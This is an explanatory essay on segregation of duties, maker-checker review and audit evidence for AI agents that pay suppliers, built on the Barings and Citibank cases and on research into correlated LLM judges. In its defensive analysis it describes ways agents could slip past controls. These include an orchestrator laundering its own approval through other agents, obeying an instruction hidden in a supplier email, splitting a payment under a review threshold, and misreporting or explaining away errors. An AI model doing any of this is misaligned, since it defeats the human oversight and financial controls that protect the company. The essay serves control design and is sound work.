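Since the bank can't tell whether anyone at the company agreed to a payment, the company has to decide who may release payments and what else they may do. The standard example of poor segregation of duties is Barings, a London merchant bank that collapsed in February 1995 after more than 230 years in business.

### Leeson's two jobs at Barings

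Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings' futures business in Singapore in 1992. Barings authorised him to trade on small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which it considered low-risk. He also bet without permission on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, and used a secret account numbered 88888, according to The Independent. His cumulative losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. By 27 February 1995 they had reached £827 million, compared with group capital of about £350 million at the end of 1994.

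Leeson could hide losses on this scale because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. He therefore controlled the records that London used to check his trading. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that this let him change the number and details of the transactions his managers saw.

The official inquiry was by a board attached to the Bank of England, which published its findings in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Chancellor of the Exchequer summarised them for Parliament the same day, and his statement is in the official record, Hansard (1995). Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings failed to carry this out. Its outside auditor in Singapore, Coopers and Lybrand, described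 the controls there as satisfactory that year. (Leeson declined to cooperate with the inquiry, and his solicitors said that its conclusions were inaccurate in various respects.)

A separate back office would have made the losses much harder to hide, but London also had chances to find them. It sent Singapore the money to cover the losses without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with known trading positions. Managers generally believed they were lending the money to clients, and didn't ask why clients with about £31 million of collateral needed more than £300 million. London also had some information about the secret account, but nobody analysed it.

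Leeson deceived his employer deliberately, but an AI agent with the same combination of duties could hide an error unintentionally. If it both releases payments and prepares the bank reconciliation, it might mistakenly treat invoice 7781 as paid, then explain the missing line on the bank statement as a timing difference.

### Which permissions an agent may hold together

Five duties matter most in accounts payable. The table shows what one agent could do, by mistake or on purpose, if its login covered two of them. "Creating a supplier" includes changing an existing supplier's bank details, and "releasing a payment" means giving the final approval that sends it to the bank.

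| Duties held together | Allowed? | What one agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Create supplier, enter invoice | No | Invent a supplier and enter a bill from it |
| Create supplier, confirm receipt | With review | Confirm a delivery from an invented supplier, though someone else must still enter the invoice |
| Create supplier, release payment | No | Change the pump supplier's account number and send $45,600 to the new account |
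| Create supplier, reconcile | No | Enter a wrong account number, then explain away the supplier statement that shows invoice 7781 unpaid |
| Enter invoice, confirm receipt | No | Copy the 400 pumps on the invoice into the goods receipt |
| Enter invoice, release payment | No | Enter a bill for cleaning that nobody did, then pay it |
| Enter invoice, reconcile | No | Post an unsupported invoice to explain a difference |
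| Confirm receipt, release payment | No | Record the twenty missing pumps as delivered, then release $48,000 |
| Confirm receipt, reconcile | No | Post a false receipt to clear the $2,400 balance |
| Release payment, reconcile | No | Match a payment it never sent to an unrelated line on the bank statement |

The table forbids nine of the ten pairs, so a company needs at least four separate parties. Some of them can be people. At the pump company, the warehouse already confirms receipts. A purchasing manager could create suppliers, one agent could enter invoices, a finance manager could release payments, and a second agent with read-only access could reconcile.

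The ERP system has to enforce these limits. If the agent's prompt tells it never to release a payment for an invoice it entered, the model will probably comply, but nothing prevents it from releasing the payment anyway. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a method for specifying and governing business agents in which ordinary code outside the model marks each proposed action as authorised, denied or in need of approval, and records the decision. The limits must hold even if the model obeys an instruction hidden in a document, such as a supplier's email.

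### How shared logins and orchestrators undo the separation

Companies often connect programs to an ERP system through a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. If five agents share one service account, the ERP system treats them as a single user with all five agents' permissions. A rule that nobody may approve an invoice they entered would then block every payment, and someone in a hurry may switch the rule off. After that, the approval history will show the same name at each step.

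*Beyond Task Success* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a purchasing agent correctly stops and waits for approval, but the record doesn't tie the approval to anyone, so nobody can later verify that the agent followed the rule. A better record includes the approver's identity, the time and a reference to the data as it stood at that moment. For invoice 7781, it would include the manager's own login next to the amount and account number that the manager approved.

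Giving each agent its own login isn't enough if one agent directs the others. Suppose an orchestrator wants invoice 7781 off its list:

1. It tells the receiving agent, "The delivery was complete. Confirm 400 pumps."
2. It tells the invoice agent to enter invoice 7781 for $48,000.
3. It tells the payment agent, "The documents match and the manager is happy. Release $48,000."

Each agent stays within its permissions, and the ERP system records three different users, but all three act on one agent's account of events. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an analysis of this weakness, which lets agents approve their own requests by sending them through one another, even though people can't approve their own.

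One remedy is to stop the orchestrator from supplying the facts. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes a test system that checks proposed investment trades against a portfolio's rules. Ordinary code fetches the holdings, so the model can't supply false ones. If a trade breaks the rules and the submitter asks for an exception, the system holds the trade until someone else authorized to grant exceptions approves it. The system recorded approved trades without executing them, so the test shows that the design can work, but not how it would perform in daily use.

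In accounts payable, the ERP system could put each matched invoice into the approver's queue with the order, the receipt and the supplier's original invoice. The orchestrator could ask about an invoice's progress, but it couldn't write the approver's instructions or tell the approver that the documents match. If the approver refuses, the orchestrator shouldn't be able to try another approver. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* likewise requires the system to check permissions again at every handoff and forbids an agent from using another agent or tool to get around a refusal.

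Conflicts can also arise across several systems without anyone giving false instructions. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company whose agents worked in four business systems. When one agent closed a sale, others recorded the revenue, bought outside services to fulfil the contract and raised the salesperson's commission. Every agent passed its access review. After nine months, internal auditors found 87 sales on which the commission was more than the company earned after paying for the outside services. Acciarri and Sullivan, who work at the accounting firm PwC, don't name the company, and the case may be hypothetical. It is still sensible, as they advise, to give each transaction an identifier that follows it through all the systems and to look for forbidden combinations across the whole chain.

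### Citibank's three approvers

Maker-checker adds a second party to an individual transaction. Citibank used three people for a payment in August 2020, and they still sent nearly $900 million by mistake. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explains how this happened in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one. Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, but not to repay the loan itself, which wasn't due for another three years.

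In Citibank's software, Flexcube, the easiest way to process the exchange, and perhaps the only one, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. By default, the software would then send the principal, about $894 million, to the lenders. To keep the money in the bank, staff had to direct it to an internal "wash account".

To override the default, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The maker, who entered the payment, filled in only the first. The checker reviewed the entry, and the approver, a senior manager, gave final consent. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver worked for Citibank in Delaware, but all three wrongly believed that one field was enough.

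Flexcube showed a warning that funds would leave the bank. The trial court noted in its 2021 opinion that the warning gave no amount, and staff expected the interest to leave the bank anyway. The staff continued, and Citibank wired the principal to the lenders.

Staff found the mistake when they reviewed the transactions the next day. Citibank asked for the money back, but lenders who had received about $500 million refused. They had a strong reason to keep it, because investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. In 2021 the trial court let them keep the money. The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't yet due. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a page that tracks the case, reports that Citibank had settled with all ten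 remaining lenders by that December, more than two years after the transfers.

A fourth person checking the same fields might well have approved the payment too. An automatic comparison of amounts would have worked better. Citibank had received enough money from Revlon that afternoon to pay the interest, and code could have stopped the payments because the total about to leave the bank was $894 million higher than that sum. An approver would also have had a better chance of catching the error if the screen had shown the amount going to each lender, calculated by the software, instead of the settings someone had entered.

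Agents could easily repeat this error. If the maker, checker and approver are all agents that learned about the payment screen from the same guide, a mistake in the guide will affect all three. For invoice 7781, the approver should therefore see the amount and account number in the actual payment file, next to the $45,600 that the company owes.

### Is a second model an independent checker?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of wrong payments, and either one can stop a payment. How many wrong payments get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones. If *p* is the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses, then

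P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is what independent reviewers would miss, and the second is what reviewers also miss because of shared errors. With *p* = 0.1, the sum is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Correlation | Wrong payments that both miss | Out of 1,000 wrong payments | Chance that the second reviewer misses one that the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.42 | 4.8% | 48 | 48% |
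| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer reduces missed payments from 100 to 64. But a manager who assumed the reviewers were independent would expect only 10.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, pairs that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. The 60% can't be used in the formula as a correlation of 0.6, because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

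Pairs of models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. An older Google model and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer to almost 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

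When one model judges another, it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company or family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they can look alike just because they are good. Their measure, CAPA, is

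*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

Nine judges then marked written answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For instance, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had answered 41% correctly and the Llama model 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar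 mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that newer models have the same problem. It tested models that judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, the figure used in the table above. Different versions of Google's Gemini had almost the same correlation with one another, 0.40, so switching providers made little difference among the best models in this test.

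*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent ones, and that adding judges beyond five made almost no difference. A standard formula helps explain why. If *n* reviewers all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. For nine reviewers and a correlation of 0.42, this gives 2.1. However many reviewers a company adds, the result can't exceed 1/0.42, or about 2.4.

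None of these studies tested models on payments, and exam questions are a poor substitute. A payment reviewer can look things up, which should help, but if all the reviewers look up the same false record, even very different models will agree.

Suppose that for 5% of wrong payments the records are false, such as a goods receipt for 400 pumps when only 380 arrived. Every reviewer misses these. Each reviewer also independently misses about 5.3% of the other wrong payments, which brings its total to 10%. Two reviewers together will then miss 5.3% of all wrong payments, and the correlation between their misses is 0.47. A third reviewer would reduce the total only to 5.01%, while a recount in the warehouse would reduce it much further.

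### One agent managing another

Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase, Claudius gave away stock and sold items at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the companies added another agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, that set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5.

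After the second agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. The second agent refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite having the second agent as its chief executive.

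The two agents also made the same mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither saw a problem. Another employee had to tell them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes the shared mistakes to the agents' use of the same model, and suspects that many of the problems came from training both agents to be helpful. That training may make an agent a poor choice for a role that requires refusing a colleague's requests.

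Claudius could also be wrong about who its boss was. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, employees persuaded it, without evidence, that a colleague called Mihir had won, and it announced that he was now the actual chief executive of the business. The project's staff had to step in. In a payables department, the ERP system's list of approvers should determine who may approve a payment, regardless of what an agent concludes from a chat.

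Project Vend wasn't a controlled experiment, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. The models are also now more than a year old. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. A third agent that designed and sold custom merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role.

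### Making agent reviewers differ

Agent reviewers are still useful. They are fast, they don't get bored, and reviewers that share some errors catch more together than one does alone. A company can try to lower the correlation between agents' errors by varying the evidence, the model and the instructions.

Giving the agents different evidence probably helps most. One agent could check invoice 7781 against the order and receipt. A second could see only the order and the warehouse's delivery records, and work out the amount owed before it sees the invoice or anyone's approval. It would get $45,600, and ordinary code could compare that with the proposed payment. The second agent can't just agree to $48,000, because it hasn't seen that figure.

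Using models that really differ from each other also helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) traces the idea to N-version programming, a 1970s method in which separate teams write the same program to make shared errors less likely, and cites other research showing that combining diverse models improves results overall. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models provided only as much evidence as 1.88 independent judges. Adding five open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, raised this to 3.83. A weaker model may therefore be useful because it fails on different cases. However, more independent evidence didn't always make the majority vote more accurate, presumably because the weaker judges were also wrong more often.

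The agents' instructions are the easiest thing to change. Two agents are more likely to give the same answer if both are asked whether a payment looks right. One could instead look only for reasons to refuse it, while the other answers fixed questions about the amount, the account and earlier payments. Narrower questions helped the judges that read agents' transcripts, and they may also make reviewers' errors less alike, although the studies here didn't test that.

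A company can measure how often two agents miss the same errors in its own work. It could put 200 wrong payments into a test copy of its ERP system and have both agents review them separately. If each agent misses 20 and their misses are independent, they should have about two in common. If they have 13 in common, the correlation between their misses is about 0.6, and the company should change the evidence or the model before it relies on the pair. As with tests of invoice screeners, the planted errors should be of several kinds, including false receipts and changed bank details.

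### Human approvers with too many requests

A human approver is attractive because a person doesn't share a model's training, but the approver needs time to check each payment. Suppose an agent prepares 600 payments a day and a manager has six hours to approve them, or 36 seconds each. If comparing the order, receipt and invoice takes three minutes, the manager can properly check only 120. The approval history will still show a human decision for the other 480, even though the manager did little more than click.

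Evidence from medicine suggests that people respond to a smaller share of prompts when they get more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a computer system's reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Some of the reminders may not have deserved attention, so carelessness may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, but someone who expects to approve nearly every request has little reason to read each one closely.

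Rare errors are also easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reading payment requests is a different task, but errors are rare there too. If an agent becomes more reliable, its remaining mistakes may become harder for a human approver to notice.

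The best remedy is to send people fewer approval requests. The trading system in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* automatically clears trades that follow the rules and asks for approval only when someone wants an exception. Similarly, code could release a payment that passes the three-way match and goes to an account the company has used for months. The manager would see new suppliers, changed bank details, invoices without a receipt and large amounts.

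Any limit on amounts has to apply to the total of a supplier's payments. If the manager sees only payments above $10,000, an agent could pay the $45,600 in five instalments of $9,120, and the manager would see none of them. An agent might do this without intending to avoid review, after learning that small payments go through faster.

Extra agent reviewers can also add to the manager's workload. A reviewer that wrongly stops 4% of good payments will send the manager about 24 false alarms a day out of 600 payments. Two independent reviewers with the same error rate would send about 47. Lowering the correlation between reviewers therefore increases the number of payments wrongly stopped, because their false alarms overlap less.

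When a payment does reach the manager, an agent's summary that begins "All documents match" may encourage the manager to agree. The screen could instead show the purchase order, the warehouse's count and the payee's account number first, and ask the manager to enter the amount owed before it reveals the agent's figure. That would be too slow for 600 payments a day but reasonable for 30.

A company can test whether its approvers are checking by adding a few wrong payment requests that the ERP system will never pay, such as one for 400 pumps when the receipt shows 380. If a manager approves three out of ten of these, the company should first look at how many requests the manager handles and what the screen shows. Adding a second approver with the same queue and the same screen could easily repeat Citibank's mistake.

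## What auditors accept as evidence that a control works

A company that lets an agent pay suppliers needs to know whether its matches, approvals and reconciliations work. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires listed companies to find out. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404(a), management assesses each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor gives an opinion on it too.

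Smaller listed companies need only management's assessment, not the auditor's opinion, and private companies need neither. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has proposed exempting more companies from the auditor's opinion. It estimates that about 60% of the companies that now need one would no longer need it, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026). The center, which represents audit firms, thinks the exemptions may be too broad. The proposal was still pending in September.

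### How an auditor tests a control

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets the rules for this work. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, deficiencies that leave a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement (roughly, one big enough to matter to investors) getting into the accounts unnoticed. The severity of a weakness depends on the misstatements it could allow, even if none has occurred yet. An overpayment of $2,400 on invoice 7781 would rarely be material, but an agent that overpays for one short delivery may well overpay for all of them.

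The auditor tests a control's design, meaning whether it would catch the error if it worked as intended, and its operation, meaning whether it does work that way. There are four methods, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What the auditor could do for invoice 7781 |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the clerk or the agent whether they compared the invoice with the goods receipt |
| Observation | Watch the comparison take place |
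| Inspection | Read the match record and the tool receipts |
| Re-performance | Take the order, receipt and invoice and work out $45,600 again |

Inquiry alone isn't enough to conclude that a control works. An agent's closing message is at best the answer to an inquiry.

An auditor has to test a control directly, because the accounts can be correct even if the control doesn't work. If all of June's payments were right, perhaps every supplier delivered in full and the check of invoices against deliveries had no errors to catch. The auditor may use tests by the company's own staff, but not by anyone with little objectivity, however competent. By the same reasoning, even an excellent AI agent shouldn't test the controls over its own work.

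Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. The company's electronic records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them.

AS 2310 covers confirmations that the auditor requests from the bank, but many outside records, such as downloaded bank statements, reach the auditor through the company. Under a new paragraph of AS 1105, the auditor has to understand where such a record came from and how the company handled it. The auditor then tests either whether the company altered the record or whether the company's controls would have prevented that. The paragraph applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so audits of calendar year 2026 are among the first to use it. The auditor will have more work if the agent can write to the folder where bank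 statements arrive.

### Fixed programs and people

A fixed program gives the same result whenever it gets the same input and settings. For entirely automated controls, Appendix B of AS 2201 therefore allows a shortcut called benchmarking. Suppose the auditor tests the ERP system's three-way match in 2025 and finds that it correctly holds invoices like 7781. In 2026 the auditor may rely on that result without repeating the test, on two conditions:

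1. The company has effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations, and the auditor keeps testing them.
2. The auditor verifies that the match hasn't changed since the earlier test.

Benchmarking suits stable, purchased software whose source code the customer can't alter. Changing a setting can change the result even when the code stays the same. If someone raises the tolerance over the received quantity from 0% to 10%, invoice 7781 now passes. Changes in the business can also make a control ineffective. The PCAOB gives the example of a control written for positive amounts, which stops working when credits begin to appear in the account. The auditor therefore has to repeat the full test from time to time.

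A person who matches invoices by hand may be careful one day and tired another, so one correct match is poor evidence that the next will be correct. Auditors therefore usually test a sample of matches.

### What 25 correct payments show

AS 2201 sets no sample size, although riskier controls need more evidence. Suppose the auditor picks 25 payments at random and finds no errors. If *p* is the true error rate and *n* the number of payments checked, then

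P(no errors found) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an error rate of 11.3%, this is 0.887²⁵, or about 5%. With a higher rate, the auditor would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. The clean sample therefore gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 11%. Larger samples do better:

| Payments checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Wrong payments in 10,000 at that rate |
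|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 25 | 11% | 1,130 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |

A small sample can be reasonable in an audit, because the auditor also tests other controls and checks account balances directly. It is much less useful to a manager who wants to know how often an agent reports falsely. If 50 of 10,000 reports are false, a random sample of 25 will contain none of them 88% of the time.

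Random samples can also miss an unusual kind of transaction. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 invoices involve short deliveries and the agent gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 25 invoices has a 78% chance of including none of them. The company should sample these invoices separately, and do the same for invoices from new suppliers and those with changed bank details.

### Where an LLM agent fits

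An LLM agent is software, but it doesn't suit benchmarking. It may handle the same invoice differently each time, as models did with repeated tasks in APEX-Accounting. The vendor may also update the model. A company can sometimes ask the vendor to keep the same version, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the documents it reads. Even if none of these changed, the auditor would know only that the agent was as variable as before.

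Sampling fits better, but each model version needs its own sample. Suppose the vendor replaces the model in September, and 15 of the auditor's 25 sampled payments date from before the change. If the other ten are correct, they show only that the new model's error rate is below about 26%. The auditor's opinion applies to the last day of the financial year, and a replacement control has to run long enough before that day for the auditor to test it. A company whose year ends on 31 December therefore has a good reason not to change models in December.

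Agents are much easier to test than people. Few accountants would match 600 invented invoices for an auditor, but an agent could do it overnight in a test copy of the ERP system. The invoices could include planted errors, and some could appear several times to show how much the agent's answers vary. The company could repeat the test after every update. It would still need to sample real payments, since real invoices have problems that nobody thought to plant.

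If the agent is a vendor's service and forms part of the company's information system, the auditor has to consider the vendor's controls too. The evidence is often a report by the vendor's own auditor. Under AS 2201, a report that covers only the design of the vendor's controls doesn't show that they operated effectively. A report on January to June also can't cover a model introduced in September.

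The auditor can instead test the company's own checks on the vendor's work, such as re-performing selected items or reconciling the output with source documents. This seems the better option for an agent, because a vendor with excellent procedures for releasing new models can still release one that misreads goods receipts.

### Official guidance up to December 2026

US regulators have so far relied mainly on existing rules. In June 2026 Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said AI was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. He also asked whether managers knew enough about the AI in their vendors' services, and what assurance the vendors gave them.

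On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on "super intelligence" in financial reporting, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026)). According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), its main point is that management stays responsible for the accounts and the controls, and can't transfer that responsibility to a technology vendor. The company is still responsible if a model update breaks a control.

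CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* points out that the PCAOB's recent changes to AS 1105 concern technology in general, not AI specifically. Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs published advice for auditors in October 2026. The advice recommends finding out early how far a company relies on AI, and considers how AI's difference from standard automation may affect the auditor's risk assessment.

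The most detailed guidance comes from COSO, a group of five accounting and auditing bodies. US listed companies generally use its 2013 framework for section 404. In February 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026). KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* stresses that the paper doesn't update the framework or set out required controls.

Emett recommends treating an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. The paper also distinguishes controls by whether management relies on that output as evidence that the control works. If AI matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves the matches after seeing only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI, and the approval doesn't make the control independent of it. The company isn't relying on the AI if the AI only suggests matches and a person redoes all or a sample of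 them.

Some of the paper's suggestions need care. In one, an agent posts reconciliation entries automatically if its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Several people have to approve any change to the threshold, and someone checks a sample afterwards. Ordinary code can enforce the threshold, but the confidence score may come from the model itself, which can be confident and wrong. The paper also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, though leading models share many errors.

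British rules rely less on the auditor. The UK Corporate Governance Code calls for boards to declare whether their material controls were effective, starting with financial years that begin in 2026. It doesn't require an auditor's opinion on the declaration, and companies can depart from the code if they explain why. The Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code, issued guidance on AI in June 2025, but it covers the tools auditors use in their own work.

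### Does the auditor have to test the agent itself?

Some people think the existing rules are sufficient if a deterministic check (ordinary code with fixed rules) stands between the agent and the ledger or the bank. Their best argument is that AS 2201 requires the auditor to test the controls that address a risk, but not redundant ones. If code calculates that the company owes $45,600 and blocks any other amount, it doesn't matter how the agent arrived at a figure of $48,000. The auditor can benchmark the code, and replacing the agent's model doesn't change it.

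Others think the agent needs testing as a control in its own right. EY argues that COSO's paper calls for real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments, not just checks of final outputs. Speakers at a December 2025 conference similarly reminded auditors to understand and document a model's design (Center for Audit Quality, 2025). The best argument for this view is that code checks only what someone thought to put in it. It can't detect that a goods receipt is a copy of the invoice. It also passes difficult cases on for a decision, and if an agent makes that decision, the agent's judgment is the control.

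The two views fit different parts of the work, and COSO's idea of reliance helps separate them. For each task, the company can ask what would stop an error if the agent made one.

| The agent's task | What else would stop an error | What the auditor would test |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the payment for invoice 7781 | Code that calculates $45,600 from records the agent can't edit | The code, and the controls over changes to it |
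| Suggest which bank line matches a payment | A person who repeats the match using the bank's own file | A sample of the person's work |
| Explain an old difference and propose an entry to close it | Nothing, if the reviewer reads only the agent's explanation | The agent, with real samples and planted errors |

For routine payments, the first view seems right as long as the agent can't alter the records that the code uses. The auditor doesn't need tests of the agent, though they may still help the company reduce blocked payments. The second view is more convincing for unusual invoices and much of the month-end close, where no code can work out the right answer. A company can avoid some testing of the agent by having a reviewer open the source documents, but this takes more of the reviewer's time.

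### Records that let someone repeat the check

SEC official Anita Doutt said that being able to retrace an algorithm's steps would be a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). A company that uses an LLM agent needs to keep enough records for someone else to repeat the check without the agent, because a second run may give a different answer and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by then.

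| Record | What to keep for invoice 7781 |
|---|---|
| Source documents | The order, the warehouse's receipt for 380 pumps, the supplier's original invoice and the credit note |
| Supplier details | The approved bank account as it stood before the payment, and how someone confirmed it |
| The check | The code, its version and settings, the data it read, the result and the time |
| Approval | The approver's own login, the time, and the amount and account on the screen |
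| Bank evidence | The bank's original file for 30 June, and the later ones that would show a return |
| The agent's work | Its instructions, model version and settings, tool receipts and closing message |
| Changes | Each change to the model, instructions, code or tolerances, with the approver and the results of later tests |

A stranger can use the first five rows to work out the $45,600 and confirm that it went to the right account. The agent's own records help explain an error, and the list of changes shows where the auditor must start a new sample. Emett recommends keeping logs of prompts, outputs, model versions and settings where AI affects important areas, but warns against so much documentation that the system loses its efficiency.

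The auditor also needs a complete list of payments, approved invoices and exceptions to sample from. The company should produce it directly from the ERP system and compare it with the bank's records. If the agent prepares the list, it can leave out an invoice it never paid, and the auditor won't find that invoice by sampling from the list.

All these records belong in storage that the agent can't change. A company can test whether the records are complete by giving the file for one old payment to an accountant who wasn't involved in it. If the accountant has to ask the agent what happened, something is missing from the file.
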